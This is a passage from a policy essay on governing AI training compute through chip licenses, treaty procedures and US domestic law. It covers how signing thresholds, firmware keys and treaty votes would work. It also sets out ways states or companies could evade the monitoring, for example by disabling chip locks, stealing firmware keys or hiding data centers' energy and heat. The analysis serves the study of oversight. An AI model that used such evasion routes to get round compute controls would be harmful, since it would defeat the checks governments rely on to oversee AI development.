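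Aguirre's licenses would be a kill switch, and the Chinese regulator had objected to even the possibility of one. They would not be a backdoor in the sense of a secret entrance, since every buyer would know about them. Each country is suspicious of the other's technology. Xiao notes that Washington has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its internal use.

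In the most dangerous case, which Aarne and Petrie describe, a state learns to bypass the locks on its own chips and then refuses to approve updates for everyone else's. Its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running, so a control meant to prevent a race puts that state ahead. The same could happen with licenses wherever a single state has a veto.

A thief who stole enough license keys to meet the signing threshold could approve forbidden runs but couldn't stop legal ones, because the real holders could still sign. Stolen firmware keys are far more dangerous, because an attacker who could also get an update onto the machines could install firmware that ignores licenses or disables the chips. An agreement should therefore keep the two sets of keys apart and require more signatures for firmware, which is updated much less often than licenses are issued.

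Countries outside the agreement would be even worse off. Aguirre's plan includes hardware mechanisms that block unsanctioned use of high-end chips in states that haven't signed, so a body in which those states have no seat could disable machines they own.

Aguirre concedes that at the national level the scheme resembles "a nationalization of computation", but considers this much safer than governments and AI companies merging to build superhuman AI. Aarne and Petrie argue that governments would accept a proposal like theirs only if they thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that such governments would impose some form of oversight anyway. This is a fair point about the alternatives, but it doesn't make the switch less dangerous if the government controlling it cares more about its rivals than about AI.

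### What the safeguards would cost

For licenses, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting the signature of any one of several major states suffice, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to sign. This 1 of 7 rule almost eliminates the off-switch, but it also almost eliminates the limit on runs, because a single lenient government could license forbidden runs by its own companies or anyone else. Requiring 5 of 7 signatures would preserve more enforcement, but three governments could then shut down a fourth's chips by withholding their signatures.

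Licenses could renew automatically unless a majority of key holders objected. A chip can't count objections, because its owner could block the messages, so each holder's server would have to sign by default. The chips would stop only when at least four of seven holders withheld their signatures, which is a 4 of 7 rule by Aguirre's formula. The office could no longer refuse on its own, and would have to persuade four governments before the current license ran out, which might take only a day for the largest clusters. Automatic renewal is therefore better suited to chips that serve customers than to large training runs.

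Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for changes to hardware rules. Every approving state must sign a new set of rules, but a majority can extend the old ones if talks fail. With three approving states, two could still refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Keeping each state's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs might prevent conflicting approvals, but the details still need research.

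*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that the FlexHEG design should be fully open source so that every party can check it. It also proposes requiring a quorum of representatives, perhaps at a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve updates. Openness weakens enforcement only slightly, by helping attackers find flaws. But it addresses only secret switches, and Aguirre's switches would be public.

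Even an open design can contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. If the blocs can't agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw to approve forbidden work by itself. But each would gain another way to stop the chip, by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

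Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse warn that states may reject chips that have to "call home" with details of their work. Chips that enforce the rules themselves need neither the reports nor the daily request for permission. Aarne and Petrie also mention a ratchet, which would allow rules to be loosened but never tightened, so no later majority could add a restriction. That would be a severe drawback here, because governments could not lower the limit as algorithms improved. They would have to start with a very low limit and raise it later.

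**National key holders.** Each government could license the chips on its own territory. No foreign state could switch them off, and the international office would only monitor. This would still work against smuggled chips and against companies that break their own country's rules. It would not stop a government that wants to exceed the limit, since that government would sign its own licenses. Other governments would have to respond with sanctions or by leaving the agreement, as they would under verification alone.

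**Military exemptions.** Armed forces could keep some chips that need no license. The exemption would have to cover a fixed number of chips at declared sites rather than particular uses because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a chip can hardly detect whether it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs. Under the 2025 limit, exempting 10,000 H100s seems tolerable, since they would need about eight years to train a forbidden model. If the limit fell tenfold, they could train one within a year, and governments would have to withdraw most of the exemption.

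An agreement could combine these safeguards according to cluster size. National governments could license clusters too small to reach the limit within a year, and only larger ones would need signatures from both rivals and three other states. At 10^27 FLOP the dividing line is about 79,000 H100s, so hospitals, banks and most military users could stay outside the office's control by using smaller clusters. Companies might try to spread a forbidden run over several small clusters, which the office would have to detect from its readings. But the dividing line would fall with the limit, so each time foreign governments lowered the limit, they could switch off more of each country's computers.

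## How a limit would bind states

In the last stage of Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human, the agency and its members agree on limits on computation, which "then take legal force in the signatory countries". This skips a step, because an international agency's decision binds a state only if the state has joined a treaty that gives the agency that power. Most agencies don't have that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, writes safety standards for nuclear plants, but its members don't have to follow them. After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it before being bound. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it.

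The treaty would also have to settle how many states must agree to a new limit, when the limit takes effect, and whether a state that voted against it has to obey. States would need these rules repeatedly, since the agency would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve.

### Five ways to set the number

A computation treaty could copy three procedures from shipping law's International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The legal database i-law reproduces the convention's amendment rules in *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* and its rules on entry into force on a separate page. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has a fourth procedure, which the UN Environment Programme publishes as *Article 2*. The UN Charter provides a fifth.

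| Procedure | Votes needed | Time to take effect | Can a state stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty (shipping) | 25 states with at least half the world's merchant tonnage must join | 12 months after they have joined | Yes, by not joining |
| Ratified amendment (shipping, main articles) | Two-thirds of members present adopt it, then two-thirds of all members must accept it | 6 months after enough have accepted | Yes, by not accepting |
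| Tacit acceptance (shipping, technical annex) | Two-thirds of members present, unless too many object later | 18 to 30 months after formal notice | Yes, by objecting in time |
| Adjustment by vote (Montreal Protocol) | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, including majorities of both developing and industrialised countries | 6 months after formal notice, unless members choose another date | No |
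| Security Council decision | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Immediately, if the Council wishes | No |

Ratification can take decades. In October 1971 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopted changes to a convention on how heavily ships may be loaded. i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* lists them as not yet in force.

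Tacit acceptance avoids this by counting silence as consent. Governments normally have two years to object, or as little as one if the members vote for a shorter period. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors have at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it applies to everyone except the objectors. Shipping rules can still work if a few states opt out, but a computation limit would lose most of its value if the United States or China did. The convention does put objectors at a disadvantage, since other members no longer have to recognise their ship certificates on that subject. A computation treaty could similarly let members refuse chips or cloud services to a state that kept the old limit.

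The Montreal Protocol's procedure is a much better fit because its decisions also bind the states that voted against them. But it covers only chemicals already on the Protocol's lists, and adding a new one takes an amendment that states must ratify. A computation treaty should therefore include from the start every kind of limit it might need. If it covered only training, its members could lower the training limit by vote but would have to ratify an amendment to limit running speed.

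The Security Council could bind even states that had joined no AI treaty, because all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it required every state to pass laws against helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. To use the same powers on AI, the Council would have to find a threat to international peace. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto such a decision, so the Council could not bind the United States or China, the two states that matter most for AI, against their will.

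The weighting of votes also affects which states can block a change. The original 1987 Protocol, in the UNEP text, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, also on the UNEP site, replaced this with the double majority of developing and industrialised countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. If votes were weighted by computing capacity, the United States could block any change by itself, but China could not. Under the double majority, the other members could outvote both.

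As with licenses, Washington and Beijing would probably each insist on a veto over changes. That would make the limit hard to lower unless the treaty set cuts in advance, as the Montreal Protocol does for many of its own. For example, the limit could fall by a factor of 2.5 every year, and a state would need the other members' agreement to stop the next cut.

### Lowering the limit from 10^27 to 10^26

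Suppose the members receive a proposal in January 2027 to cut the training limit tenfold. Both the Montreal and the shipping rules require at least six months' notice, so the members vote in July. The table assumes formal notice of the result goes out two months later and algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the rate Aguirre cites.

| | Montreal rules | Shipping rules, fastest | Shipping rules, default |
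|---|---|---|---|
| Members vote | July 2027 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Formal notice goes out | September 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| Deadline for objections | None | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| New limit applies | March 2028 | March 2029 | March 2030 |
| Improvement in algorithms since the proposal | 2.9-fold | 7.3-fold | 18-fold |

The Montreal timetable is realistic. Members adopted one set of cuts on December 7, 1995, and most took effect about eight months later, on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). An earlier set also took about eight months, from June 29, 1990, to March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

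Under the default shipping rules, the new limit of 10^26 FLOP would be out of date before it applied. By March 2030, a developer could do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 in January 2027, more than the old limit of 10^27. China could also object and keep the old limit while everyone else moved to the new one. If the blocking rule used computing capacity instead of tonnage, an American objection would block the change for everyone.

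Even the Montreal timetable leaves eight months between the vote and the new limit, which gives companies time to rush through large training runs. In that time, the example cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster like the one that trained GPT-6 Astra could finish a whole run of 10^27 FLOP. The members could prevent this by choosing an earlier date or by telling the office to accept no new declarations above 10^26 FLOP from the day of the vote.

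Heim and Koessler think that thresholds may need revising much more often, every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposed AI treaties by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, comes closest to that speed. It lets the head of the agency change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a 15-member council approves it, by majority vote if the members can't reach consensus within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto. This procedure is fast enough, but it lets one official halt the world's largest training runs for up to a month, which the governments that host them seem unlikely to accept.

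A fast procedure also has no effect until states agree to use it. The IMO's members provisionally approved a plan to charge ships for greenhouse-gas emissions in April 2025. But on December 4, 2026, they postponed adoption for the second time, until October 2027. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* attributes the delays to pressure from the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) points out that most countries had backed the core design. The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), so even if the members adopt the plan in October 2027, the first binding rule will come nearly four years after provisional approval.

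The dispute is partly about what the simplified procedure covers. Several delegations argue that mandatory payments don't belong in the annex that the plan would amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). A state that opposed a lower computation limit could make a similar argument if the agency changed how it counted operations at the same time.

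### What states would have to promise

Besides the limit itself, the treaty would have to require states to let the office measure computation on their territory and to accept its refusals of compute permissions. Aguirre's 2025 appendix covers some of this in a few sentences, while the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty has 15 articles.

| Clause | Aguirre, 2025 | If Anyone Builds It draft |
|---|---|---|
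| Meters and locks | Chip makers must meet requirements at least as strict as the American ones | The agency may use devices on or near chips and restrict chips' speed, links and number formats |
| Reporting | Chips report directly to the agency | States update a register of their clusters every 90 days, and the agency monitors use on site |
| Refusals | Not stated for the agency | The agency can deny or pause a declared run |
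| Military computing | Not mentioned | No general exemption, but checks depend on how sensitive a site is |
| Inspections | Not mentioned | States must open suspected sites within 24 hours |
| Disputes | Not mentioned | The accused state must explain itself within 5 days, after which the council can step in |
| Withdrawal | Not mentioned | 12 months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its large clusters |

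The treaty would have to require meters and locks on chips already in use as well as new ones. It would have to require direct reporting and bar governments from blocking or altering the readings, while allowing for ordinary network failures. It would also have to define what it counts. The If Anyone Builds It draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which would settle most of the problem with number formats.

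A clause on refusals would have to bar the host government from signing a license that the office has refused, and require it to stop the owner from installing firmware that ignores licenses. In Aguirre's 2024 scheme, a chip halts if the office doesn't answer, whereas under the draft a declared run may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. The draft's rule protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but a state could exploit it by flooding the agency with declarations.

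The clause on military computing is probably the hardest to negotiate. Even if an exemption covered only a fixed number of chips, the other side would want to count them, and armed forces are reluctant to let foreigners count their equipment. The draft applies its limits to governments as well as companies and leaves the agency to adapt its checks to each site.

Its limits are also much lower than Aguirre's. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the ban quickly. But a threshold of 16 chips would bring many universities and hospitals under monitoring.

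The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each state, and a majority of the council must approve each one. The 24 hours before inspectors enter are long enough to erase a training log or carry off a model on a storage device, but not to move 10,000 chips unnoticed. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, so the agency would keep lists of acceptable people to avoid delays.

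The withdrawal clause is meant to avoid a weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member leave on three months' notice and keep what it has built. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The If Anyone Builds It notes on chip production raise the same concern about a country that joins, builds its own chip industry and then leaves. The draft is therefore stricter about transfers of chip-making machines than about transfers of chips, which last only a few years. A state that no longer accepts the limit is unlikely to surrender the computers it wants to use, even if the treaty requires departing members to hand over their clusters.

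### When a state breaks the agreement

If a government blocks the chips' reports but leaves the locks in place, its own clusters stop when their licenses run out, unless it can sign new ones. This is the best case for Aguirre's scheme, because the government gains nothing by blocking the reports.

The other members could still gather evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs records and financial intelligence. None is foolproof, and the paper's examples of evasion include putting a data center inside a power plant and pumping its heat into a large body of water.

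If the government also disables the locks, refusing licenses has no effect. This is the main objection to relying on a technical veto over states. The chips are inside the country, its engineers can work on them for as long as they like, and its police can keep inspectors out. Sealed enclosures would make tampering harder, but most chips in use don't have them. A state with a million unlocked H100s could break either limit within about a month. Against such a state, the locks would mainly provide a warning, and only if the reports stopped or inspectors noticed the tampering.

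The warning might not leave much time. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows five days for an explanation and one for access to a site, a total of six days before counting the council's vote on an inspection. In that time, the example cluster would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within both limits. A cluster of 400,000 chips like Astra's would perform about 2.3 × 10^26, more than twice the lower limit.

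Members could respond by cutting off the state's supply of new chips, spare parts and software. This would hurt the state over several years, as its old chips failed or fell behind, but it wouldn't stop a run that takes a month. The agency could also refer the case to the Security Council. The IAEA's board referred Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Council could not have imposed them on a permanent member, which has a veto.

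The general law of state responsibility also allows a state injured by a breach to take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations toward the violator until the violator complies again. The response must be proportionate and can't involve force. Suspending the computation limit is more awkward, because each state owes that promise to every other member. If the United States exceeded the limit in response to a Chinese violation, it would also be breaking its promise to Japan. A treaty would have to specify when a violation by one state frees the others from the limit.

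The proposals differ most on how far members may go:

- Aguirre relies on export controls against states that don't join, and on technical support for those that do. At the first stage, the United States could also lift its own pause if other countries refused to follow.
- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would back an inspection agency with a separate agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building on existing export controls.
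- Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if audits found unacceptable risks.
- The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the council demand that a state give up hardware, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the computers involved, including those of a state that never joined or has left.

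Only force, the draft's last resort, could physically stop a determined state within days. Using it would risk a war, possibly between nuclear powers, and its legal basis is weak. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so an agreement among members can't make it lawful to use force against a non-member.

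Milder punishments work only if there is time for them to hurt. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model of two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, they comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Once they believe AGI is close, later punishment deters them much less. RAND suggests making each state's position after AGI depend on its conduct beforehand, and setting this up early, while ordinary punishments still work. It is hard to see who would enforce this arrangement against a state that had just won the race.

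### States that never join

A state that stays out has no obligation to obey the limit, so members can only put it at a disadvantage for not joining. The Montreal Protocol did this through trade. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A country that wanted to keep trading in those chemicals had a strong reason to join.

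Chips give members similar leverage, but it is weakest against China and the United States, the two countries whose participation is essential. Most small states can't make advanced chips and would lose access to new ones if members withheld them. The If Anyone Builds It notes suggest that these states could still rent monitored chips in member countries, which would reduce the harm to them but also weaken their incentive to join. China has its own chip makers and has lived with American export controls for years. Cutting off the United States would require the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to withhold lithography machines, processors and memory from an ally they depend on for their security.

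The leading country also has the least reason to join. Daley's War on the Rocks essay concedes that if a large lead in frontier AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no incentive to accept even monitoring, let alone a limit. Monitoring becomes attractive when neither side expects a lead to last and both fear being surprised.

### Talks under way in December 2026

No current talks are publicly about monitoring computation, and the closest are between the United States and China. In September 2026 the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. An incident channel is for telling the other side that something has gone wrong, whereas the office would need routine reports before anything did. According to The Korea Times, talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners have focused on financial stability and misuse by malign actors.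 The article proposes adding loss of control to the agenda.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Such a rule would not require either country to count the other's computing operations.

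Governments at the UN agreed in November to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The rules would cover how armed forces use such weapons, not how much computation goes into a model.

The September call for an international AI institution is more relevant because it at least mentions verification. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing and independent audits. They also want these countries to prepare common red lines for the AI summit in Geneva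 in June 2027.

A binding treaty looks unlikely for now. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs essay, sees little hope that the United States and China will agree now on a treaty to control the pace of AI development. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Trump strongly opposes binding AI rules, and the Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. The president would have to submit a treaty to the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it. Wiblin thinks there is probably enough support in both parties for stricter export controls on China, which could give Washington more to bargain with if it ever wanted a treaty.

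Trager proposes an international body that would set standards for AI, modelled partly on the boards that coordinate financial regulation. It could agree on how to count operations and what a signed reading should contain without first agreeing on a limit. RAND recommends that governments also start domestically, with registries of computation, licensing and audits of data centers, because a state that can't see what its AI companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is keeping its promises.

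## How a limit would bind companies

A treaty binds the states that join it, and companies such as Nvidia and data center owners can't join. A company that trained a model above the limit would therefore usually break no law until its own country had made the treaty part of its domestic law. In the United Kingdom that takes an act of Parliament, while Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly. The United States falls between the two. It matters most because it has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and the leading chip designer.

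The limit would need a statute, even though an unlicensed chip halts whether or not any court would enforce the office's refusal. Without a statute, the owner could legally install firmware that ignores licenses, Nvidia could legally sell chips without the lock, and a customer whose chips stopped could sue Nvidia for breach of contract.

### What the statute must do

The best American model is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. It implemented a treaty under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants.

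| Task | Computation statute | 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meters and licenses | Chip makers must build them in and owners must keep them working | Nothing similar |
| Reports abroad | Chips report to the office, whatever secrecy laws or contracts say | Companies report on certain chemicals, and the government may pass confidential information to the international inspectorate |
| Offenses | Running a large cluster without a license, tampering with a meter, making a false declaration | Making, holding or using a chemical weapon is a crime, and blocking an inspection can bring a fine |
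| Refusals | Nobody may run or license work that the office has refused | Nothing similar, since the inspectorate doesn't approve companies' production |

Congress would have to write the first and last of these from scratch. It should also define the offense narrowly. Prosecutors used the 1998 Act against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a romantic rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read the Act that broadly. A ban that started at Aguirre's 2025 threshold for regular permission, about 1,000 H100s, would not cover small machines.

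Congress passed the 1998 Act 18 months after the United States ratified the treaty. At Aguirre's rate of 2.5-fold a year, algorithms would improve almost fourfold in that time, so a computation statute should be ready before ratification.

### Why a promise to comply is not enough

A Texas court sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. A treaty required the authorities to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they never did. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

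In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself shows that it should take effect without one and the Senate ratifies it on that basis. Lawyers call the second kind self-executing. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the judgments of the International Court of Justice, which the justices read as a promise of future action by Congress and the president. The Charter's only remedy for a broken promise is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The justices took this as further evidence that the judgments were not meant to bind American courts. They also held that the president alone can't turn such a promise into law.

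A computation treaty could easily repeat this wording. If it has members "undertake to comply" with the office's refusals and take disputes to the Security Council, an American court would probably find that a refusal has no legal effect on an American company.

The treaty could instead state that it is self-executing. The U.S. Supreme Court left this option open when it said that a country can agree by treaty to be bound by the result of an international adjudication, as long as the arrangement is constitutional. How readily courts should find treaties self-executing is disputed. *Executing Foster v. Neilson* (Sloss, 2012) describes a debate between "nationalists", who generally want courts to have a limited role in applying treaties, and "transnationalists", who oppose them. This debate matters less for the office because the plan needs criminal penalties, and on the usual view a treaty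 can't create a federal crime by itself. The plan therefore needs approval from the House of Representatives as well as two-thirds of the Senate.

### When the limit changes

A later case concerns decisions treaty members make after ratification. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses the members agreed were critical. In March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for such uses, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced. They added that countries should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for ignoring the conditions.

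The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the members' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. They imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the judges said, nobody would think that American law had changed.

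The court avoided deciding the constitutional question by treating the decisions as political commitments. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted a week after the ruling that commentators had seized on the constitutional reasoning.

The ruling is also narrower than it may appear. It concerned decisions about exemptions, which both sides agreed were not "adjustments". Adjustments are changes that members make by vote under Article 2(9) to tighten the Protocol's limits, and Congress had defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include those that members adopt. The case is therefore weak evidence that courts would reject a statute that adopts later computation limits automatically. It also isn't evidence that such a statute would survive a challenge, since nobody had asked the court about one.

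Congress can also stop U.S. rules from updating automatically when an international limit changes. After the members of the Montreal Protocol voted in 1997 to phase out methyl bromide by 2005, Congress told the EPA to follow their schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998, and to be no stricter. AI companies would probably lobby for a similar clause.

A computation statute could refer to the limit in three ways:

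| The statute contains | What happens when the members lower the limit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A number, such as 10^27 FLOP | Congress has to amend the statute | Congress may take years, or never act |
| A reference to the treaty limit "as adjusted" | The new limit applies on the treaty's date | A court may find that Congress gave away its lawmaking power |
| An order to a US agency to adopt each new limit | The agency issues a rule | The agency may be late, or companies may sue it |

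The last option looks best, because an American agency makes the law on instructions from Congress. But the agency's rule could come too late, since the EPA took nine months to turn the members' decision on methyl bromide into a final rule, and the Montreal procedure can bring a new limit into force about eight months after the vote. Congress could let the agency issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The Commerce Department used one for data centers in November 2026, and it took effect four days after its release.

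Refusing a single run is legally harder than lowering the limit for everyone. A refusal applies the treaty to one case, so it is more like the exemption decisions and the judgment on Medellín than like an adjustment. A statute that only told companies to obey "the treaty as adjusted" might make a lower limit legally binding but not a refusal. Congress would have to provide for refusals separately, or have an American agency issue them in its own name.

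### Searches of chips and data centers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. In *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard law journal article, Lu (2025) argues that the amendment's effect on monitoring depends on the type of information. Records of how much computing power a customer used, and for how long, are probably unprotected because the customer has already revealed them to the cloud provider. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1979 to the phone numbers people dial. Lu argues that training data a customer has encrypted with a key the provider doesn't hold would probably stay protected, because the customer deliberately kept everyone out.

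Courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud, and scholars disagree. Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that encryption can't create a right to privacy because it is like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment never protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data. In 2018 it ruled that phone companies' records of a person's location could be protected, partly because they reveal so much. An AI company could argue that a year of hourly readings from its chips is just as revealing, although businesses generally have weaker privacy claims than individuals.

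The office's hourly count is on the legally safer side of the line Lu draws, but the records it would need to apply Aguirre's full counting rule are not, because they would reveal content. Lu accepts that the data that are easiest to collect legally may be the least informative about the risk.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so whether it applies also depends on who does the monitoring. Nvidia, which offers an optional monitoring service, is a private company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs, along with the customers' names, addresses and payment details. Lu thinks this would not have made the providers government agents, because they would have had to report only what they already knew. A law that forced chip makers to monitor continuously would be harder to defend on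 that ground, and would have to rely on the argument that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect operation counts.

Lu's analysis also mostly concerns cloud customers, but some of the largest clusters belong to the companies that train on them. To inspect those clusters, the office's inspectors would enter a company's own premises. American courts usually require a warrant for that, or at least a chance for the company to object before a neutral official. They make an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries, including gun dealing and mining, and declined to add hotels.

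The 1998 Act avoids the dispute by requiring the government to ask for consent first. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant under a general inspection plan. For a challenge inspection, which another state demands because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A computation statute could copy this. But the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty gives a state only 24 hours to open a suspected site, and a judge might not accept an unexplained 5 percent surplus in the readings as probable cause.

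### Trade secrets and forced speech

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. If the government promises to keep a company's data secret and then discloses them, it may owe compensation. A company that submits data knowing that the government may disclose them has a much weaker claim. Before any company submits chip readings, Congress should therefore decide who may see them.

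The 1998 Act exempts confidential business information from public-records requests but allows the government to share it with the inspectorate. The Senate was stricter about physical evidence, approving the chemical weapons treaty on the condition that no sample from an American site would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. A similar condition on chip readings would rule out direct reporting to an office abroad, so the office's staff would have to read the data in the United States.

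Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the verifying, how they would protect the data, and whether government access would violate privacy or proprietary rights. They propose that firmware collect only a few critical facts, such as whether a run has passed a threshold. They also mention snapshots of the model's weights, but this is hardly limited collection, because the weights are often a company's most valuable secret.

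The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak. Lu expects courts to allow mandatory reports of plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks would be more vulnerable, because the answer is partly opinion. Lu objects most to laws that would make cloud providers write software to decrypt customers' data. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never resolved Apple's argument.

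Nvidia could try the same argument against a license check. It has publicly promised that its chips contain no kill switches, and the statute would make it write one. The argument seems weak to the extent that the check only counts computation and halts the chip. Many courts distinguish code that expresses something from code that performs a function, and a license check doesn't have to reveal anything about a customer's work.

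AI companies may also resist less than these objections suggest. Bernabei and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an American-led international agency to verify computation, and that leading laboratories signed voluntary safety commitments. But they still expect some companies to oppose on-chip verification even if it exposes nothing private. Supporting an agency in a hearing is also much easier than letting it lock a data center. Overall, the US Constitution looks compatible with metering and with inspections under a warrant, but much less so with open-ended access to code and data.

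### Export controls as a substitute

A president who couldn't get a statute through Congress might use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department require a license to export advanced chips and attach conditions to that license. For example, the department could approve exports only of chips with firmware that halts without a separate compute license.

The department has just claimed more power over chips it has already let out of the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center anywhere abroad that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China,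 Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch estimates the threshold at about 750 H100s, as UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

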